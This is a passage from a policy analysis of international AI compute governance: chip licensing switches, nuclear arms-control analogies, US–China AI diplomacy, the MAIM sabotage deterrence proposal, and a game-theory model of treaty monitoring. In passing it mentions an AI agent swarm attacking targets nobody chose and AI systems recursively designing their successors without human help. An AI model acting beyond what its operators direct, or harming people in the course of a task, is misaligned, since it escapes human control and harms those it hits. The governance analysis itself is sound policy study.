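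That might persuade buyers in Malaysia, who now face licensing requirements, but it is unlikely to persuade Beijing, which is already holding back imports of H200s to avoid depending on American suppliers. The controls would cover Chinese chips only if China required them too. The draft treaty is based on the assumption that it would, and would stop chip production at any factory that inspectors can't monitor. The two countries would still need an agreement, which hardware controls could make easier to enforce.

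The switch itself is also a danger. Anyone who stole the signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it, and destroying all copies of the key could disable those chips permanently. As hospitals and armies come to rely on AI, an enemy would have good reason to try. Petrie recommends storing backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips, and issuing licences that last for days so that chips keep working during a network failure.

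Longer licences also give cheats more time before anyone can stop them. With week-long licences, 20,000 H100s can perform 3.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, more than three times the draft treaty's limit. Licences lasting only a few hours would prevent this, but an outage of the same length would then shut down every chip the authority supervised, so no licence length protects against both cheating and outages.

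### Who controls the controllers

Even if a switch for disabling chips worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide who may use it. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China would set policy and could disable chips whose compliance it couldn't verify. Both members could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Other countries might join discussions but couldn't vote unless the Council admitted them.

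The United States and China would restrain each other to some extent, since inspectors from both would have to approve any large training run in either country. But a surprise inspection would need the consent of the whole Council, so the United States could block one in Nevada and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. Brazil could not block any inspections. The two powers would each have to rely on their own spies to find out what the other was hiding.

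Military and intelligence sites could also receive more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treating these sites differently could weaken the agreement if countries see it as unfair. Even without this exception, the treaty would constrain its two operators less than anyone else.

Governments could use the same powers against their own citizens. An agency that knows where every large cluster is, reads the training code and keeps track of researchers could easily use safety as a pretext to refuse a licence to a political opponent or a foreign competitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology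 ever made.

That argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the surveillance all that time to prevent a concentration of power that wasn't imminent. If nobody can control superintelligence, the case for the treaty has to rest on the risk of extinction, which is already the main reason given for proposing it.

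Shared keys address one kind of abuse, in which a single government uses the switch for its own ends. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs signatures from *k* of them, then *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block the licence by refusing to sign. Raising *k* therefore makes it harder to approve a dangerous run but easier to shut down a harmless one.

With five governments and *k* = 3, it takes three to approve a licence and three to block one, which is a reasonable balance. Two governments can't achieve this balance, because if one signature is enough, each can exempt itself, and if a licence needs both, either can switch off the other's chips by not signing. A shared key would therefore work better with more holders than the draft treaty's Council would have at first, though each extra holder slows agreement.

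Unlike shared keys, privacy-preserving checks limit what the operators learn. For example, a secure processor could run an inspector's test on a secret model and release only "pass" or "fail". The inspector never sees the weights, and the developer can't study the test to cheat on it. This would ease much of the companies' fear about their trade secrets. But the developer has to trust that a secret test is fair, and both sides have to trust the chip that runs it. A government can also still use a "fail" as an excuse to shut down a rival, even if it learns nothing else.

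The two measures work best together, because one limits what the operators can do and the other limits what they can know. They don't protect against key holders who cooperate, as the US and China might if both wanted to keep a third country from building its own models. They also don't cover chips that an operator has kept out of the system.

Baker and colleagues describe a more modest arrangement, in which each state signs its own licences on a small set of known chips and the other state monitors everything those chips send and receive. Neither state could shut down the other's data centres, but each would know what the other had approved. A state that saw a licence it considered dangerous would have to respond by other means.

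## Comparison with nuclear arms control

For about eighty years, governments that distrust each other have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, largely by controlling a physical input. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have these weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues call this record a proof of concept for governing a sought-after technology with both civilian and military uses, and they compare AI chips with uranium.

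### How governments control nuclear material

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Most nuclear power stations need fuel that is 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The same machines can make fuel or bomb material, and enriching natural uranium to 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%.

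Breakout time, in the nuclear field, is the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. If that takes *W* units of enrichment work, and the state has *n* centrifuges that each do *s* units a year, then

*t* = *W* ÷ (*n* × *s*)

Starting from natural uranium, one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let the country enrich uranium with 5,060 old centrifuges, each of which did about 0.9 units a year:

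5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years

With a large stock of uranium already at 4%, Iran would have needed only about four months, so the agreement capped the stock too.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, checks that civilian material stays in civilian use. Its basic method is bookkeeping. The operator of each plant declares what it holds, and inspectors work out whether anything has gone missing:

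missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. The amount they measure rarely matches the plant's records exactly, because the material often moves through the plant as powder, liquid or gas. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, inspectors can't rule out a loss of 80 kilograms from the records alone. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb.

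Bookkeeping also covers only what a state declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned the full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. It then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Inspectors did detect a false declaration in North Korea, where their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But the IAEA can't punish a violation itself. It can only report it to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a response.

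Supplier countries also control nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell listed goods only under agreed conditions. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan nevertheless sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Chips beside uranium

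Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium, since both are long, expensive processes that outsiders might be able to monitor. They point out that the match isn't exact. Chips do the work instead of undergoing it, so a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Easier to control |
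|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each listed item that also has non-nuclear uses | A single company at some steps | Chips |
| Counting | Often a powder, liquid or gas | Separate objects with serial numbers | Chips |
| Detection | Radiation | Nothing a border detector could find | Uranium |
| Evidence of use | The level of enrichment | None in the chip itself | Uranium |
| Civilian use | About 440 power reactors, plus research and medicine | Millions of chips, in most industries | Uranium |
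| Copying the product | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Uranium |

The advantages of chips are real but easy to overstate. Huawei's front companies apparently obtained chips from TSMC despite its near-monopoly, and inspectors can count only the chips they know about.

The lack of evidence of use matters most for breakout time. A state usually has to run its centrifuges for weeks or months to turn reactor fuel into bomb material, and inspectors may notice. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model as soon as somebody loads different software. Using all its chips, Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size reported for GPT-6 Astra, in less than four weeks. To guarantee a year's warning of such a run, an agreement would have to limit each country to about 107,000 H100s that could work together,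 a fourteenth of what Colossus 2 has. Inspectors who only confirmed that the chips were serving customers would provide much less warning.

Published weights are an even bigger difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Soviet spies stole a bomb design from the Manhattan Project in 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to test a bomb, in large part because it had to produce the plutonium. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it the same day. Sastry and colleagues found no parallel in nuclear history, and they urged governments to put controls in place before capable models became widely available. Models with certain hacking abilities already are.

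Sastry and colleagues also note that nuclear terrorism has never happened, and partly credit the control system. The difficulty of enriching uranium is probably a large part of the reason too. No terrorist group can build an enrichment plant, so governments have mainly had to watch other states and guard existing stocks. With AI, they would also have to guard against individuals using rented servers.

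Nuclear history can inform AI governance despite such differences, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that use the comparison. Critics often conclude that the differences make it useless, but Hatz finds that most of what these works gain from nuclear history doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. These works take from it concepts for describing rivalry between states, warnings about policies that failed, and examples of ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously. Learning that a nuclear policy is unsuitable for AI is also useful.

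This is a sensible defence of studying the nuclear case, but it gives little support for copying that case. Hatz's selection of works also favours the analogy, because it includes only those that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI. A paper that only argued that the comparison is misleading would probably not have qualified.

### A treaty with two sets of rules

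The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which all tested a bomb before 1967, may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology. The same five nuclear-armed states hold the vetoes in the UN Security Council.

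*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at 190 states. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though many members don't recognise its departure. No other state had left by July 2026. The treaty is therefore still in force almost everywhere, but its 2022 review conference ended without an agreed text, and many members complain that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed.

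So the NPT falls well short of equal application, because it constrains most of the world's governments but exempts those with the largest arsenals. Finke's survey of earlier agreements includes two with more equal wording, but neither has restrained powerful states any better. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for all its 189 parties, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret programme, which Boris Yeltsin later admitted. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons for every state that joins, but none of its 95 signatories has nuclear weapons.

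Hatz takes one explanation for why so many states accepted an unequal deal from a study by Boudreaux and colleagues. Once each superpower could devastate the other, both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small, and they could press their allies to sign. Weaker states also benefited, because a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have one either, and inspections gave some assurance that they didn't. Many weaker states also had a powerful ally to protect them, and wanted reactors.

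China, which first tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, initially denounced the NPT as a superpower scheme to preserve a monopoly. It joined in 1992 as one of the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. An AI agreement that gave China the same status as the United States might appeal to Beijing for similar reasons, even if it treated other countries worse.

Other countries might be harder to persuade than in 1970. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have a modern economy, but one that gives up advanced AI may fall behind in most industries. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe meant to make up for this. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict chips and other inputs to countries that stayed out. Other researchers in the review worry that any such club would deepen global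 inequality. Much would depend on whether "sharing benefits" meant dependable access to strong models or only a promise of it, like the nuclear powers' unfulfilled promise to disarm.

### Plans that freeze one country's lead

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was far more ambitious than the NPT. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. It refused, and tested its first bomb in 1949.

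Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival can't be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. That seems right, but the Baruch Plan alone is weak evidence for it. Hatz lists several other causes of the plan's failure, including the emerging Cold War, concerns about sovereignty and American domestic politics, so Stalin might have rejected a fairer plan too.

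The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another agreement in Finke's survey, suggests that countries sometimes accept second place. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan signed partly because it could not afford an unlimited race against richer rivals. In 1934 a more confident and more militarist Japanese government gave notice that it would leave. By then the treaty had restrained battleship building for over a decade, which would be a very long time in AI.

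*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. The Soviet Union had a similar suspicion about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

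Whether an agreement on compute would preserve America's lead depends on what it limits. If the United States and China both stopped adding chips today, America would keep its roughly sevenfold advantage in compute. An equal cap on training runs would stop America from doing larger runs that only it has the compute for, but it could still run far more copies of a permitted model. An equal cap on chips would remove that advantage too, but American companies would have to switch off most of their data centres. Washington might therefore refuse to sign an agreement that Beijing considered fair.

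### Verifying limits on countable objects

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on limits that each could check. Their first agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Satellites couldn't detect how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, while the number of launchers hardly changed. A cap on chips would similarly give developers even more reason to increase what they get out of each chip, and better algorithms are much harder to detect than missiles.

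Later treaties allowed on-site inspections. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged lists twice a year, gave each missile a unique number, and could each carry out 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile, and their hosts opened it with the warheads covered. The inspectors could count the covered shapes without learning anything about the design.

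AI inspectors would need a method like this to protect trade and military secrets. Sastry and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring of computations with current techniques. They suggest trials modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites to show that their methods worked. In 1990 both countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of such tests.

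Mauricio Baker, who later co-wrote the study of six verification layers, examined this history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker is fairly optimistic, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators have managed. To prepare, Baker argues, engineers need to develop secure, affordable ways for inspectors to check how chips are being used without exposing secrets. Governments also need to set up a basic verification system early, even if it has gaps, so that they can close them quickly if they later want a strict agreement.

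That conclusion applies to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Neither preparation is far along, and every year of delay makes the task harder because better algorithms shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, broke down despite good verification. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty. The treaty expired in February 2026. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the meeting as either a possible turning point in world history or a photo opportunity that people will soon forget.

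### How an AI treaty might end

Under most proposals for limiting AI, the limits would end once developers know how to build more powerful systems safely. Finke looked for guidance in earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found that none includes a condition for ending once its purpose has been fully achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Several let a member withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

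Finke recommends an initial term of five years for a treaty that caps training compute. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members hadn't agreed on those conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. This borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on cuts. Finke would impose the cap at once, though, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion.

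A member could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose four months based on how quickly an outsider that had just obtained enough chips to catch up could build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond. The notice period works less well against a member that already has large data centres. A superpower could prepare its data and code during the four months, then complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's a few weeks after leaving.

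Five years is also a long time to keep a cap fixed. Finke accepts that developers would go on improving their models under it, with better data and algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after five years developers could do with a cap of 10^24 FLOP what had once taken 2.4 × 10^26. If it fell tenfold a year, they could do what had once taken 10^29, a hundred times more than GPT-6 Astra reportedly used. A treaty that held back the leading developers would probably slow this progress, but the cap might still lose most of its effect before the new organisation had decided when to raise it. The organisation would therefore also need the power to lower the cap.

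### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments are far from any such treaty. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Official talks on AI safety then lapsed for about two years.

Talks between the United States and China on AI revived at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit nevertheless produced two small agreements, listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026): a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about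 AI incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report. On nuclear proliferation, the two rivals already agree about whom they want to restrain, since the Xinhua list includes a shared position that Iran must not develop nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both men wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,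 said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

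None of these understandings limits anything an inspector could count. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions is especially hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

Researchers are trying to close this gap. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which examines how governments can turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses verifying them through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also considers how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both would trust. The researchers' claims are modest, since the methods vary in maturity and still need testing with governments and industry. But the paper is some evidence that experts on both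 sides can work on the details together, as American and Soviet scientists did before 1988.

It is less clear what would bring the two governments to an agreement. Salib and co-author Simon Goldstein argue that the United States should offer a deal that restrains both countries, and be ready to restrict China's access to chips if China refuses. Thorbecke takes nearly the opposite view, that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips".

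The threat has some force, since export controls keep China short of compute. The US government is evidently willing to tighten the controls, as it announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting. However, Beijing is already holding back imports of H200s, and each new restriction gives it another reason to make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them rigorously, but says something in between is more likely. Half-enforced controls are a weak threat, and after so many changes of policy, Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington would keep a bargain.

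If the threat did work, the United States would be rewarding restraint with the equipment that the agreement was meant to limit. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could, in a single cluster, complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 65 days. Each shipment would therefore shorten China's breakout time, so inspectors would have to be in place before the chips arrived. Canada supplied India's reactor on a promise of peaceful use, without inspections, and the promise did not prevent India's 1974 nuclear test.

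## Comparison with mutually assured destruction

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union restrained each other by threat as well as by treaty. Each could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so starting a nuclear war would have been suicidal. Strategists call this condition mutually assured destruction (MAD).

MAD doesn't depend on goodwill, which gives it an advantage over most AI safeguards. A leader who would gladly destroy the other country has the same reason to hold back as one who wants peace, and neither has to sign a treaty or admit inspectors. But MAD deters only nuclear attack. It didn't stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads or fighting each other's allies, or other countries from acquiring the bomb.

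### Why the nuclear threat works

Retaliation deters an attacker only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive the first strike. Missile submarines are very hard to find at sea, and both superpowers also spread their weapons across silos, bombers and mobile launchers. A small fraction of the weapons can be enough. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of the 1,550 warheads that New START let each side deploy, about 78 would remain, one for each of the attacker's 78 largest cities.

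The victim must also know whom to retaliate against. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, and the missile's path shows where it came from.

Mutually assured destruction requires both sides to recognise the act that would bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear power can tolerate a rival's warheads and has to respond only when the rival launches them. Leaders must also want to survive and must control their own weapons.

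These conditions have never held perfectly. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, find some reassurance in MAD having worked even when its assumptions were under strain. But that record is partly luck, and since one failure could have killed hundreds of millions of people, decades without one are weaker evidence that MAD is reliable than they seem.

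### Could retaliation deter an AI attack?

If one state uses AI to attack another, MAD still applies as long as the victim has its nuclear weapons. It would stop applying if AI could disable those weapons first. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might make this possible.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. He argues that an attacker couldn't rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and that the defender could deploy decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, considers a more speculative attack in which tiny drones block missile launchers,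 and expects it might still leave dozens of warheads working.

Fearon's argument is strong for large arsenals. A strike that disabled 99% of 1,550 warheads would leave about 16, and no sane government would trade 16 cities for a victory. However, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike is technically infeasible.

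The attacker would often be hard to identify. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods. Anthropic could trace the espionage campaign of September 2025 partly because the hackers had used accounts on its service. If they had run a downloaded model, investigators would have had only the traces left on the victims' computers.

The other two conditions also fit AI badly. A rival's AI gets stronger gradually, so there is no single moment comparable to a missile launch. Presidents still want to survive, but an AI system can do harm that no president ordered. For example, nobody chose the targets of the agent swarm in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, so a threat of retaliation could not have protected those targets. At most, it could have made the developer more careful beforehand.

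### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless can't rely on retaliating afterwards. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, described a form of deterrence that would work earlier. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Knowing this, no state would start one. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not calling for attacks. They also recommend ways to make that situation more stable.

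The threatened attacks escalate in steps, each giving the rival a chance to back down before the next. A state would begin with covert sabotage of a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres. If those failed, it could bomb data centres or their power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the earlier steps from turning into a war, governments would explain in advance which projects they consider intolerable, place data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them.

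MAIM's threat of sabotage depends on the same facts about computing hardware as compute control does. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If developers could train a dangerous model on a few scattered servers, a saboteur would have no worthwhile target.

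A terrorist group has no such data centre to lose, and its leaders may not mind dying. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore pair the threat of sabotage, which is meant to deter states, with nonproliferation for actors who can't be deterred. Governments would treat AI chips somewhat like the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, checking that they go to legitimate users, and developers would guard their model weights. But smugglers have moved far more chips than a terrorist group would need, and the group can download a strong model anyway.

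Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM would restrain even a state, taking the United States as the leader in AI. This figure is the product of the probabilities of three steps. China must expect that American superintelligence would strip it of power (about 70%), China must then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60%). These probabilities are personal judgements, and raising or lowering all three by ten percentage points would change the result to 39% or 15%, respectively.

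### Drawing a line that a rival can see

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of an intolerable project is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that AI takes over research gradually. A country could approach an intelligence recursion in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Amodei says AI already speeds up the development of the next AI, but it would be hard to say exactly when that began.

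Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and to explain what they won't accept.

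The power grid is a poor comparison, though, because everybody notices a national blackout, whereas research passes from people to machines inside a company and the change may show up only in its records. A warning period of months also helps only if a rival can tell when it has started. A state needs to know roughly where its rival stands, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it can deter that rival without publishing an exact line.

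AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the threshold is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal for MAIM. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also lists this difficulty among the limits of the nuclear analogy. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to let in inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspectors to tell it when to carry out its threat.

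*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful. Stability requires each side to be able to monitor and sabotage the other's projects well enough, and governments could deliberately make both easier. That would take unusual restraint from the side with more to hide. A threatened government could instead spread its training across many small sites, which would be expensive, but a state could afford it.

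MIRI would set the line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. The threat of sabotage would then enforce a limit on compute instead of replacing one. This would make violations much easier to spot, but it would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Delay, escalation and the temptation to strike first

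A nuclear bomb destroys its target, but sabotage may only slow an AI project down. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can restore the last good copy. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, which physically damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. In the war games MIRI's analyst observed, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other, and both still made progress, but more slowly.

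America also has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so an attacker would have to destroy about 86% of it to bring America down to China's level. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think sabotage has to stop a project for good. The threat makes a race more expensive, because the rival must pay for protection, and it may push developers towards less alarming methods. A government that fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk also reveals its intentions. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to gain time, but it implies that a determined state might carry on.

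A state would have to attack more than AI projects to threaten more than a delay, and doing so would risk nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. MAD therefore hinders MAIM, because nuclear weapons deter attacks on the data centres that a rival is threatening to destroy.

Under MAD, a country whose submarines will survive an attack can also wait to find out whether a warning is real. Waiting is dangerous under MAIM because a finished superintelligence might be able to prevent the sabotage. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first.

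Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, describing MAD as retaliation and MAIM as pre-emption, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This distinction answers one of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody learns who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the pressure to attack early comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that an agreed ladder of smaller steps is safer than improvisation.

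*Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, since an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. But it points out that MAIM can't work unless the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. It also expects this deterrence to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply gives a reason to prefer MAIM to an unmanaged race, but it doesn't make MAIM as stable as MAD. They hope only that it will last some years, until states can build a verifiable regime.

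RAND researchers have proposed borrowing a different part of Cold War strategy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would protect and disperse its data centres, keep up with the other's progress and prepare its society for AI-related emergencies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of progress.

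These plans come closer to MAD, because a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike early. They also remove MAIM's restraint on development. Hiding and dispersing data centres to protect them from missiles also makes them harder for inspectors to find, which would make an agreement to limit compute harder to enforce.

### When monitoring takes the place of bombs

States may not need sabotage at all if they can detect cheating early enough to resume their own AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much monitoring that would take. Two countries have agreed to pause frontier development, with one of them about six months ahead. Each can keep its word or secretly advance. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice:

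| This country's choice | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 (cooperate) | 0.6 (wait) |
| Advance | 3.2 (break out) | 1.0 (race) |

Gan calculates these numbers from assumed values for survival, strategic control and costs. Survival is worth 1, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them breaks out. Cooperation carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and costs 0.2, while a race carries a 40% risk and costs 0.8:

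Cooperate: (1 − 0.10) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

Race: (1 − 0.40) × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Now suppose the countries monitor each other. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret advance, and let *w* be the response window, the number of months the other country has to respond before it loses its lead or its strategic position. Cheating goes undetected for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*). If the other country finds out in time, it resumes its own programme and both get the racing value of 1.0. The threat to resume is believable because waiting is worth only 0.6.

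A country that cheats therefore gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it doesn't. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*)

which means

*m* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ *w* ≈ 0.383 ÷ *w*

With a window of 12 months, the countries need about 0.032 findings a month. This low rate is equivalent to a 32% chance of catching the cheat within the year. The earlier condition for deterring a cheat gives the same result, because a cheat loses 1.5 if caught and gains only 0.7 if not.

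The burden of monitoring also can't exceed the benefit of cooperating. Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month. The 0.032 needed at the start is well below this maximum.

### Why the response window shrinks

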